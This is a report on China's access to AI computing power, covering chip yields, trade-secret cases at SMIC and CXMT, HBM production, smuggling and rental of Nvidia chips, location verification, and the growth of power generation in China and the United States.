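Making a chip takes hundreds of steps, so small losses at each step compound. If each of 500 steps spoils one chip in 1,000, about 61% of the chips survive. If each step spoils five in 1,000, only 8% do.

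Engineers take measurements to find the steps that cause defects. Between steps, machines check sample wafers for particles and measure the width of lines and the thickness of films. At the end, testers probe every chip and map the failures. A ring of failed chips near the wafer's edge may mean uneven etching, while a failure at the same spot in every exposure suggests a flaw in the mask. The engineers then change a setting, process more wafers and compare the results. Some faults are so rare that engineers can't distinguish them from chance until the factory has made thousands of chips, which is one reason engineers at busy factories learn faster.

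SMIC gets its final results slowly. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend processor, whereas TSMC needs about three at similar nodes. An engineer who waited for the finished chip before each change could try four changes a year at TSMC but only one or two at SMIC. In practice, checks between steps reveal problems earlier, and some of the eight months may be spent waiting for packaging or memory.

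A stolen recipe gives a rival the order of the steps, the materials and the target dimensions, which can save years of failed experiments. But the rival's engineers still have to find the faults in their own factory, and if they lack one of the machines, they also have to redesign every step that uses it.

### What SMIC and Samsung gained from TSMC

TSMC sued SMIC in the United States in 2003, three years after SMIC was founded. It accused SMIC of hiring more than 100 TSMC employees and asking some of them for confidential process documents. SMIC settled in 2005 for $175 million. TSMC soon sued again, and in 2009 a California jury found that SMIC had misused its trade secrets. SMIC agreed to pay another $200 million and give TSMC about a tenth of its shares.

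The documents and the people helped SMIC become a working chipmaker within a couple of years, but it did not catch up with TSMC. TSMC began volume production at 28 nm in 2011, and SMIC followed in 2015. TSMC started production at the next major step, which it calls 16 nm and SMIC calls 14 nm, in 2015, and SMIC followed at the end of 2019.

Liang Mong-song, a senior TSMC researcher, left the company in 2009 and joined Samsung in 2011. TSMC sued him, and in 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court upheld an order that barred him from passing on TSMC's secrets and from working for Samsung until the end of that year. By then Samsung was already producing 14 nm chips, having started some months before TSMC began at 16 nm. Samsung was an expert chipmaker with its own research programme, so Liang was not solely responsible, but TSMC clearly considered his knowledge valuable.

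Liang became co-chief executive of SMIC in 2017. Two years later SMIC was producing at 14 nm, and by mid-2022 it was shipping 7 nm chips, according to *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026). TSMC had reached 7 nm in 2018, so SMIC was still about four years behind, as it had been at 28 nm. Keeping pace was an achievement, since SMIC had lost the chance to buy EUV machines in the meantime. Liang credited a team of more than 2,000 engineers.

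A more recent case involved TSMC's 2 nm process. In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged three engineers, alleging that a former TSMC engineer who had moved to the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron got confidential documents from two who still worked at TSMC. They said he wanted to help Tokyo Electron improve its etching machines and win orders for TSMC's 2 nm lines. The prosecutors sought prison terms of 14, 9 and 7 years, and later also charged Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary. No rival 2 nm process is known to have come from the documents. A toolmaker could use them because it already built the machines they concerned, whereas SMIC would have lacked much of the equipment for the rest of the process.

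### How CXMT learned to make memory

The strongest evidence that know-how can move comes from ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest maker of DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. Zhu Yiming, a chip entrepreneur, and the city of Hefei launched the company in 2016 without a memory design or a manufacturing process. By the second quarter of 2026, it had the fourth-largest share of the world's DRAM revenue, at 10%, according to Counterpoint Research figures in Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026).

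CXMT started with technology from Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) report in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* that CXMT's leaders once said they had obtained about 2.8 terabytes of Qimonda's technical documents. In 2019 CXMT also licensed many of Qimonda's patents. The most useful idea was a memory cell with its control wire buried in a trench, a layout that all three leading DRAM makers now use in some form.

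CXMT hired people who could interpret the documents. Karl-Heinz Kuesters, who had spent 24 years at Qimonda and its parent companies, knew which of Qimonda's design choices to keep and how to move a memory cell from the laboratory into mass production. Ping Er-xuan brought experience from Micron, SanDisk and the American toolmaker Applied Materials. Wang and colleagues credit CXMT's later progress more to these experts and China's own engineers than to the documents.

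South Korean prosecutors say some of the know-how was stolen. In February 2025 a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for leaking DRAM technology to CXMT. In December prosecutors charged ten more people. They said a researcher leaving Samsung had copied about 600 process steps by hand, and that CXMT had adapted them to its own equipment and begun making a more advanced class of DRAM in 2023. The alleged theft may well have sped up CXMT's move to more advanced DRAM, but it cannot explain how the company entered the market, because CXMT had been selling memory since 2019.

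CXMT's progress therefore owes a great deal to other companies' know-how, which counts against treating yield as a physical barrier. A notebook and a few dozen well-chosen recruits can carry a surprising amount of that know-how, but they did not make CXMT's progress quick or cheap. The company first made an annual profit in 2025, after losses that still amounted to 36.65 billion yuan (about $5 billion). Hefei's state investors had funded 80% of the first phase and kept paying for almost a decade. Wang and colleagues estimate that in early 2026 CXMT's cost per bit for DDR5, the current standard for computer memory, was still more than 30% above that of its three larger rivals. A worldwide shortage made the company very profitable despite these higher costs.

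CXMT also remains behind technically. Ahmad and Wagner opened Huawei phones from late 2025 and found CXMT memory in some and Samsung memory one generation newer in others. CXMT has since begun mass-producing its next generation, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026).

### SMIC's best process

The phones' main chip, the Kirin 9030, comes from SMIC's N+3 process, the latest version of its 7 nm technology. Ahmad and Wagner of the research firm SemiAnalysis measured 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than the 107.7 million of TSMC's N6 process, introduced in 2020. SMIC needed two rounds of multipatterning for its finest wires, which repeat every 32.5 nm, while N6 needs only one because its wires repeat about every 40 nm. SMIC also saved space by placing electrical contacts directly above the working part of each transistor.

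The Kirin 9030 is much less efficient than its density suggests. Its fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's low-power cores draws 1 watt and does 20% more integer calculation. That is over five times as much work per watt. Apple has better designs and uses newer TSMC processes, so the comparison exaggerates how far SMIC's process trails TSMC's N6. Two of the Kirin's three types of core also failed to hold their rated top speed, which Ahmad and Wagner attribute to heat, power or stability.

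TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* also finds that N+3 is denser than SMIC's previous process but well short of the commercial 5 nm processes from TSMC and Samsung. Ahmad and Wagner think a SMIC successor to N+3 could reach 138 million transistors per square millimetre, close to TSMC's 5 nm, but with more masks, higher cost and less room for error.

A teardown cannot reveal the yield, because only working chips are sold. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) predicts low yields for large chips on N+3 and calls the process unviable for data centres. But Epoch AI thinks Huawei makes the Ascend 950 on N+3, with smaller dies than before. If so, low yield makes the chips expensive but doesn't stop Huawei from making them, and Chinese buyers with few alternatives may pay more.

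Published yield figures are scarce. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that almost 40% of Huawei's latest AI chips worked, up from 20% a year earlier. For the 6.65 cm² dies of the Ascend 910C, the Poisson formula gives 0.14 defects per square centimetre at a 40% yield and 0.24 at 20%. SMIC's actual defect densities were probably higher, since Huawei could sell chips with some units switched off and TSMC had made many of the dies.

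Estimates of capacity are also uncertain. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis expected SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below to reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called these figures conservative. Huawei is building its own factories, and Tom's Hardware reports that their output could eventually exceed the current output of SMIC's comparable lines. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) describes SMIC as China's only 7 nm-class contract chipmaker and reports that it used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter. That percentage seems to cover the whole company, including its many older lines.

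The Chinese government has directed SMIC to license its N+2 and N+3 processes to its competitor Hua Hong, according to Ahmad and Wagner. Hua Hong will have both the recipe and SMIC's cooperation, so its early yields should show how much of SMIC's experience the licence can transfer. Controls that name SMIC would also be less effective if a second company could make the same chips.

### High-bandwidth memory and packaging

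High-bandwidth memory is harder to make than CXMT's usual products. The manufacturer drills thousands of tiny holes through each DRAM die, fills them with metal to form vertical wires, thins the dies and stacks eight or more of them. One bad layer can spoil the stack. If each layer succeeds 95% of the time, 66% of eight-layer stacks work and 54% of twelve-layer ones. The dies are also three or four times as large as those for ordinary memory, according to Tom's Hardware, so fewer fit on each wafer.

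Packaging then puts the stacks and the processor dies on an interposer, a sheet of silicon with thousands of fine wires. These wires are coarser than those inside a processor, and making them does not require EUV. But a mistake at this stage can destroy several good processors and memory stacks at once. Huawei plans to put more silicon in each package, so each failure will cost it more. XMC, a Wuhan chipmaker, is one of the Chinese companies working on the problem, and it bought equipment to package about 3,000 wafers of HBM a month.

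Until 2026 Huawei relied mostly on foreign memory. Samsung shipped 11.4 million HBM stacks to China, according to an estimate reported by the hardware news site Wccftech. At eight stacks per chip, that is enough for about 1.4 million Ascend 910Cs. The United States restricted these sales in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile during 2026. Most of the Samsung memory is also an older type that doesn't suit the Ascend 950DT.

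The Chinese company CXMT is trying to replace foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) with its own. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported in August 2026 that the company had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, the type that brought in most HBM revenue that spring. In October, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that only 20% to 30% of CXMT's output was usable, compared with about 70% at SK hynix. One of them said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK hynix's previous generation. CXMT planned limited production by the end of the year, although its memory would cost more than foreign equivalents. Samsung was by then selling the next generation, HBM4.

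The low yield limits output as much as a shortage of equipment would. Suppose a wafer holds 500 HBM dies and one Ascend 950DT needs 48 of them, in six stacks of eight. At a yield of 25%, each wafer supplies enough memory for 2.6 chips, and at 70% it supplies enough for 7.3. Wang and colleagues expected CXMT to devote about 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026, up from 5,000 a year earlier. That could supply roughly 940,000 Ascends a year at the lower yield and 2.6 million at the higher. Reuters describes "limited production", which suggests 30,000 wafers may be too optimistic.

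CXMT also has a commercial reason to hold back on HBM. Ordinary memory is so scarce that it currently earns higher margins than HBM, and CXMT's operating margin reached about 70% in the first quarter of 2026. Wang and colleagues expect the Chinese government to push the company towards HBM, with capacity rising to 55,000 wafers a month in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028.

### How many AI chips China makes

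Estimates of Huawei's output differ widely, partly because analysts count different things. A US Commerce Department official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. SemiAnalysis put shipments at four times that number, according to The Decoder, and Epoch AI's figure is almost the same as SemiAnalysis's. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* relays a Bloomberg report of Huawei's plans for that year.

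| Who estimates | Year | Huawei's AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 2024 | 507,000 |
| US Commerce Department | 2025 | At most 200,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | 2025 | 805,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 800,000 |
| Bloomberg's sources | 2026 | 600,000 Ascend 910Cs; up to 1.6 million dies for all models |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million |

Stockpiles may explain much of the gap for 2025. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei had stockpiled over 2.9 million TSMC-made dies by getting around export controls. An estimate of what China could make by itself would exclude those. Bloomberg's figures for 2026 are lower than Epoch AI's partly because an Ascend 910C contains two dies, so 1.6 million dies would make only 800,000 such chips. Bloomberg's figures also date from 2025, while Epoch AI's estimate is more recent and agrees with a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's own expectations.

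Epoch AI reaches 1.5 million by adding up the memory that Huawei can get:

- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, which probably use a slower kind of memory related to that in phones
- 430,000 Ascend 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled HBM
- 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with HBM from CXMT and XMC
- 80,000 Ascend 950DTs with smuggled HBM

Chinese-made HBM thus accounts for only 16% of the chips. Even that may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported on 25 November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. Huawei sells what it calls its own HBM but has not named the manufacturer.

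The 1.5 million chips together would have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's 2026 output would equal about 23 million. Other Chinese companies add to the total. Cambricon aimed to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, but Tom's Hardware thought factory capacity, yield and memory could each limit its output.

Memory now limits Huawei more than processor production does. Its 1.07 million Ascend 950s need 2.14 million processor dies. If a wafer holds 140 of these dies and 35% of them work, Huawei needs about 3,600 wafers a month, or 6% of the capacity that SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to have in 2026. Even at a 10% yield, it would need only about a fifth of that capacity. It has secured 43%, though its phones use some of that. Huawei also gave the 950PR only half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, which would make little sense if it had plenty of HBM.

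Smaller designers may well be short of both SMIC capacity and memory. Liang and Li stressed SMIC's limited capacity but did not compare it with memory. The 13 companies that share the capacity Huawei and Cambricon leave also have to find memory. Reuters reports that MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, two of China's smaller AI chip companies, raised prices along with Huawei and Cambricon as memory costs rose.

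Memory should become less of a bottleneck as CXMT expands. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM over Huawei to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, when the weaker performance of Huawei's chips will matter more. Ma reports that SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, likewise expects AI memory supply to roughly match demand after mid-2028, while computing chips may stay scarce. If CXMT's yield approached SK hynix's before then, the memory shortage could ease sooner, even without new machines.

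## Finished chips: physical goods that can still be smuggled or rented

Chinese factories and memory makers fall short of demand, so Chinese companies have good reason to look for chips abroad. Some have bought them through front companies, some rent them in other countries, and a few have bought them under American licences. Export controls have not kept advanced chips out of China's reach. But smugglers have to buy and ship every chip, unlike a model's weights, which a thief needs to steal only once.

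Performing 10^26 operations in 100 days would take 29,000 H100s, which would cost nearly $1 billion at $34,000 each. At eight chips per server, they would fill more than 3,600 servers weighing about 130 kilograms each, or some 470 tonnes in total. Shipments of that size leave invoices, customs declarations and bank transfers, so investigators can often work out where the chips went, though usually after the shipment.

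### The Megaspeed affair

The $34,000 price comes from customs records on Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. It split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023. By November 2025 it had imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs data that Thairath Online relays from Bloomberg. More than half were from Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation at the time. Megaspeed's customers included Alibaba. Renting to Alibaba was legal as long as the chips stayed outside China, and investigators want to know whether they all did.

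The US Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and American officials inspected it in person. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 the Commerce and Justice departments confirmed that Justice was leading a criminal investigation. The departments also said that prosecutors had charged 17 people in six separate chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration.

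Singapore has run its own investigation since February 2025. It doesn't enforce other countries' export controls, so its police are looking for false declarations. The country's Ministry of Home Affairs (2026), in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd*, describes servers that passed through Singapore to Malaysia and may then have gone elsewhere. In February 2026 the police concluded that they had insufficient evidence of declaration offences by Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, but they warned her for giving them information she knew to be inaccurate. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people. The ministry complains that the American server maker Super Micro gave it little help. Records of the servers' movements are spread across several countries, and no single government can easily see them all.

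On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, so exporters need a licence to send them any American-controlled goods. The department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out.

On 8 December, prosecutors charged Shuwei Shao, a Chinese electronics executive, with conspiring to divert Nvidia servers to China. They allege that he was working for Megaspeed and customers in China. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) summarises the indictment, which also names two former Super Micro officials, Yih-Shyan Liaw and Ruei-Tsang Chang. Super Micro had put a compliance hold on Megaspeed in February 2025. Prosecutors allege that Liaw then arranged for a Japanese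 company to order more than 1,000 servers on Shao's behalf. At eight chips per server, that would be about 8,000 chips.

Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Shao and Chang are fugitives. Ting-Wei Sun, a broker in the same case, pleaded guilty in October to conspiring to violate export control laws. Megaspeed, which calls itself a "legitimate and lawful business", is not one of the three defendants.

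Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November during an investigation into his ties to Alice Huang (no relation). US intelligence agencies suspected her of spying for China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in wake of affair* (2026), but Singapore did not investigate her for espionage. Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November, after its board heard from senior US officials. The board has set up a committee on export controls and is still investigating reports that a foreign intelligence service targeted him. President Trump said the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Jensen Huang, according to Orton's *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (2026). The week before the December indictment, Jensen Huang told lawmakers that Nvidia had found no evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips.

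All the published charges and official statements concern chips and servers. No official is known to have alleged that anyone took Nvidia's chip designs.

### Front companies and Sophgo's dies

The table lists the main American smuggling cases from an April 2026 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, which investigates competition with China. Most of the charges remain unproven.

| Case | Charges announced | Value | Alleged route |
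|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, California | August 2025 | Tens of millions of dollars | At least 21 shipments through Singapore and Malaysia |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | November 2025 | $3.89 million in payments from China | Malaysia and Thailand |
| Operation Gatekeeper | December 2025 | At least $160 million, including attempted exports | Chips relabelled under an invented brand |
| Super Micro | March 2026 | $2.5 billion | A Southeast Asian company posing as the final customer |
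| Thai front companies | March 2026 | $170 million | An attempt to order 750 servers |

In early March 2026 the known cases came to perhaps $200 million, or about 6,000 chips. By the end of the month they came to nearly $3 billion, or over 80,000 chips, mostly because investigators had found one more large scheme. That scheme, the Super Micro case, makes up almost nine-tenths of the total value. There may be others that investigators haven't found.

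The buyers at the end of these routes are harder to identify. *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (Bloomberg, 2026) cites anonymous sources who said Alibaba was one of several final customers for the Super Micro servers. A senior American official told Reuters in February 2026 that DeepSeek held banned Blackwell chips, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Earlier press reports had put the number of chips at several thousand.

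*Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) describes another group of buyers, universities, whose known purchases are small. Reuters found in January 2024 that the Harbin Institute of Technology, which is on the Entity List, had bought six of Nvidia's A100 chips, and that another blacklisted university had bought one. Six chips can support a research project, including a military one, but are no help in training a leading model.

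The largest known leak involved dies that had not yet been made into finished chips. In October 2024 researchers took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a processor die made by TSMC, which American rules had barred from supplying Huawei since 2020. The House committee says Sophgo, a Chinese design company, ordered nearly 3 million of these dies as its own product and diverted them to Huawei. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei.

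If Huawei put all the dies into Ascend 910Cs, which use two each, it could make almost 1.5 million chips. Each is about 80% as fast as an H100 on paper, so together they would equal about 1.2 million H100s. That is probably more computing power than all the known smuggling cases combined. But unlike a leaked design, the stock of dies shrinks with use, and TSMC has stopped supplying more.

### Renting chips abroad

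A Chinese company can also use an advanced chip without bringing it into China. The House committee cites reports that ByteDance was using about 36,000 Nvidia B200s in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud, and that Alibaba was training its latest Qwen models in Southeast Asian data centres. A B200 does about 2.25 times as many 8-bit calculations per second as an H100, so ByteDance's chips would equal about 80,000 H100s. In April 2026 the committee complained that American rules still placed no restrictions on access through the cloud.

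A Commerce Department rule of 16 November requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule also covers exports to five more countries, which Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026) lists as Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil. Reports conflict on when it takes effect. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) says it took effect on 19 November, while Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) says it takes effect after 90 days, which would be in February 2027. Different parts of the rule may start on different dates.

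Governments can end a rental more easily than recover a smuggled chip, because rented chips remain in a country that may cooperate. A data centre landlord can also cut off a tenant without government action. In February 2026 a data centre company owned by Bain Capital told lenders that it had given all 68.4 megawatts of the capacity set aside for Megaspeed to another customer, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026).

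However, a new rule that ends rentals can stop future training runs but can't recover models that tenants have already trained. A Chinese company that rents 29,000 chips for 100 days can send the finished model home as a file and run it on Chinese chips. Rental thus turns access to physical chips into information that can be copied.

### Licensed sales to China

The United States has also allowed some sales directly to China. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licences for chips such as the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, case by case. Under the rule in the Federal Register (2026), an exporter must certify that the American market has enough of the chip and that making more for China will not take factory capacity from American customers. The buyer must have adequate security procedures, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the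 chips.

Beijing was slow to let the chips in. Deliveries were still negligible in July, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company's licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

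Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips, far fewer than the 400,000 that the House committee had thought possible. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said without explaining why that the company was no longer shipping these products to China, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The licensing rule remains in place.

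### How much computing power gets through

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Experts consulted by The New York Times in October 2025 thought smuggling networks had moved "perhaps hundreds of thousands", according to World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, a repost of the newspaper's article.

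The range is so wide because nobody can count smuggled chips directly. Analysts can approach the number in three ways:

- **Court cases.** Adding up the chips in known cases gives a rough minimum. It leaves out every scheme that worked, and some cases include chips that never reached China.
- **Missing chips.** Analysts can compare the chips a country imports with the data centres able to run them. Megaspeed's 136,000 chips would need roughly 200 megawatts before cooling, about three times what it had reserved with Bain's company. That doesn't prove that any chips are missing, because Megaspeed had other sites. An inspector would have to add up the power at all of them.
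- **Chinese demand.** Tenders, resellers' listings and reports about particular data centres show that banned chips are in use. Resale prices also help, since a small premium over the official price suggests that supply is plentiful. But one batch may appear in several listings, and some listings are fraudulent.

The next table compares these quantities in H100 equivalents. The Huawei figure comes from Epoch AI, and the other conversions are rough. The rows overlap, since some of Huawei's 2026 chips, for example, contain dies ordered by Sophgo.

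| Computing power | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| Smuggled into China in 2024, by CNAS's estimate | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| H20s sold legally to China in 2024 | About 150,000 |
| Servers in the Super Micro case (alleged) | About 75,000, or more if many were Blackwells |
| ByteDance's reported rental in Malaysia | About 80,000 |
| Licensed sales in the quarter to October 2026 | About 80,000 |
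| Sophgo's dies, if Huawei used them all | About 1.2 million |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 880,000 |
| Compute owned by the five largest American holders at the end of 2025 | About 10.7 million |

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the export rules, and it had about 15% of the H100's speed. SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to deliver more than 1 million H20s to China in 2024. If the smuggled chips were mostly H100s, CNAS's central estimate implies that smuggling brought in about as much raw computing power that year as legal H20 sales did. The figure in the last row is 71% of a world total of 15 million H100 equivalents, and some of that equipment is outside the United States.

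Smuggling therefore matters a great deal for training individual models but little for running AI across a whole economy. With 140,000 H100s, Chinese companies could do nearly five training runs of 10^26 operations at once, if they could gather enough chips in each place. The controls have probably not stopped a determined Chinese company from training one strong model. But 140,000 chips are only slightly more than 1% of what the five American companies owned a year later, and even several hundred thousand would be a few per cent. For economy-wide use, Sophgo's dies and Huawei's own production add much more than smuggling does.

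### Checking where a chip is

Most tracking today relies on paperwork and visits. Nvidia made spot checks at Megaspeed's sites several times in 2025. But such visits can fail. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants set out dummy servers for inspectors after the real ones had left. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American officials had also hidden tracking devices in server shipments, but only in those they already suspected.

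Location verification would let the chip itself provide evidence of where it is. An advanced chip can hold a secret cryptographic key that its manufacturer can recognise. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. Since the signal has to go there and back,

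maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a server in Singapore gets a valid reply from a chip in 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. It cannot be in Shanghai, roughly 3,800 kilometres away, because a reply would take at least 38 milliseconds. A slow reply proves much less, since ordinary network delays could explain it. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the chip's location, usually to a country but not a building.

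Regular checks could reveal that a chip sold to Malaysia was no longer responding from near Malaysia. Dummy servers would also fail the checks, because they lack the right keys. An export agency could then send inspectors to the few customers whose chips failed instead of visiting everyone. It would rarely get the missing chips back from China, but it could block the next shipment to the same customer.

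Nvidia has built software of this kind. Reuters reported in December 2025 that it would be optional for customers and available first on Blackwell chips. A voluntary system mostly helps honest owners keep track of their equipment. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require exported chips to have some form of protection against diversion.

Nvidia objects to compulsory controls inside its chips. In August 2025 its chief security officer argued that backdoors and kill switches would give hackers a way in. This is a strong argument against a remote kill switch. It is weaker against a location check, which doesn't require the ability to disable a chip remotely, though any extra software with access to a chip's keys could contain flaws.

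Foreign customers might also distrust the checks, even harmless ones. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, and cited American calls for tracking features. If buyers in other countries react the same way, compulsory checks could reduce Nvidia's sales and help Huawei. Nvidia has an interest in making this argument, but the risk is real where buyers have an alternative. Few buyers outside China have one in 2026, because Huawei cannot meet demand even at home.

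Privacy is a smaller problem if the system reports only which country a chip is in, because large data centres are hard to hide. A more basic limitation is that a chip's location does not identify its user. ByteDance's rented chips in Malaysia would pass every location check, so a government that wanted to stop rentals would still need to know who the data centre's customers are.

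## Energy: impossible to steal, but who can withhold it?

Whether a spy can steal something and whether anyone can deny it to a rival are separate questions, but the word "chokepoint" covers both. A spy can't copy an EUV machine or a gigawatt of electricity. ASML can refuse to sell China the machine, but no foreign company or government can withhold electricity from China, because China generates its own. ByteDance also rents chips that run on Malaysian electricity, which Malaysia can supply without an American licence.

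### What the two countries build

China had 3,890 gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity at the end of 2025, 16.1% more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua (2026). That implies it added about 540 GW in one year. American developers added 53 GW that year, the most since 2002, and planned 86 GW for 2026, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026).

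China will probably add less in 2026. *China to Quicken Power Buildout in Second Half* (Zhu, 2026) reports that an industry association expects about 400 GW. That looks realistic, because capacity reached 4,160 GW by the end of October, about 270 GW more than in January (*截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量达41.6亿千瓦*, Xinhua, 2026), and China added roughly 140 GW in the last two months of 2025. The American plan is less certain. Solar, battery and fossil-fuel projects added only about 22 GW in the first half of 2026, according to the list of new plants examined in *So Much Solar* (Gearino, 2026).

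| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity added in 2025 | 53 GW | About 540 GW |
| Expected for 2026 | 86 GW | About 400 GW |
| Additions that are dependable at peak demand | About 15 GW a year | About 85 GW of thermal plants in 2025 |
| Slack or strain | Largest grid has a 14.4% reserve against a 20% target | Average plant ran 36% of the time in 2025, down from 39% |
| Data centres | 21 GW of new sites in 2026 | Electricity use by internet data services up 44% in the first half of 2026 |

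The totals overstate how much dependable power both countries added, because solar panels produce nothing at night. Of China's 2025 additions, 315 GW were solar and 119 GW wind, according to pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026). The 85 GW figure comes from the growth in thermal capacity, mostly coal, which rose by 6% to just over 1,500 GW, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 5 February 2026* (2026). The American 15 GW is SemiAnalysis's estimate of how much new capacity grid operators can count on when demand peaks. The two measures differ, but they suggest China's lead in new dependable power is nearer sixfold than tenfold.

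The average Chinese power plant ran 312 fewer hours in 2025 than in 2024, and Yicai's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026) reports a further drop of 214 hours in the first ten months of 2026. This decline is weaker evidence of spare capacity than it seems, because adding solar panels lowers the average even if every coal plant runs as many hours as before.

The median US power plant waited under 20 months to connect to the grid in 2005 and 55 months by 2023, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026). The evidence for China is anecdotal. Rui Ma, founder of the media company Tech Buzz China, toured the country's AI industry and told Fortune (2025) that people there treat power for data centres as a "solved problem". She added that she was not an energy expert.

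### How far power limits American data centres

If trends continue, American AI data centres could need 100 GW by 2030, not far below the 120 GW that all of US industry used on average in 2025. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Epoch AI's Ostrovsky (2026) thinks supply will "probably" keep up. US generation has hardly grown for decades, but neither has demand, so past growth is weak evidence of how fast developers could build. Energy is also cheap compared with chips, so a company that can afford the chips can pay extra for power. xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days.

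Ostrovsky also points to existing capacity. Utilities build for the few hours of highest demand, and American coal and efficient gas plants ran at only 50% to 55% of capacity over the past decade, according to S&P Global. If data centres partly shut down at peak times, cutting their annual energy use by 0.25% (the equivalent of about 22 hours of complete shutdown), the grid could accommodate another 76 GW. Ostrovsky concedes that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy.

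Grid operators are more pessimistic. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, forecasts that it will not have enough power to meet demand in the summer of 2028. PJM, which serves an area from Chicago to New Jersey, fell about 6.5 GW short of its target when it bought capacity for 2027 and 2028. NERC, which oversees grid reliability in North America, expects shortfalls within a decade in 13 of the 23 areas it assesses. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), the SemiAnalysis study behind the 15 GW estimate, calculates that the country's spare dependable capacity will run out by 2027.

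Demand forecasts may be too high. By October 2025, developers had asked to connect 143.5 GW of data centres in Texas, where demand from all customers has never exceeded 85.9 GW. Many requests are speculative, and some developers file the same project in several places. But SemiAnalysis tracks individual buildings instead of requests, and it still finds a shortage.

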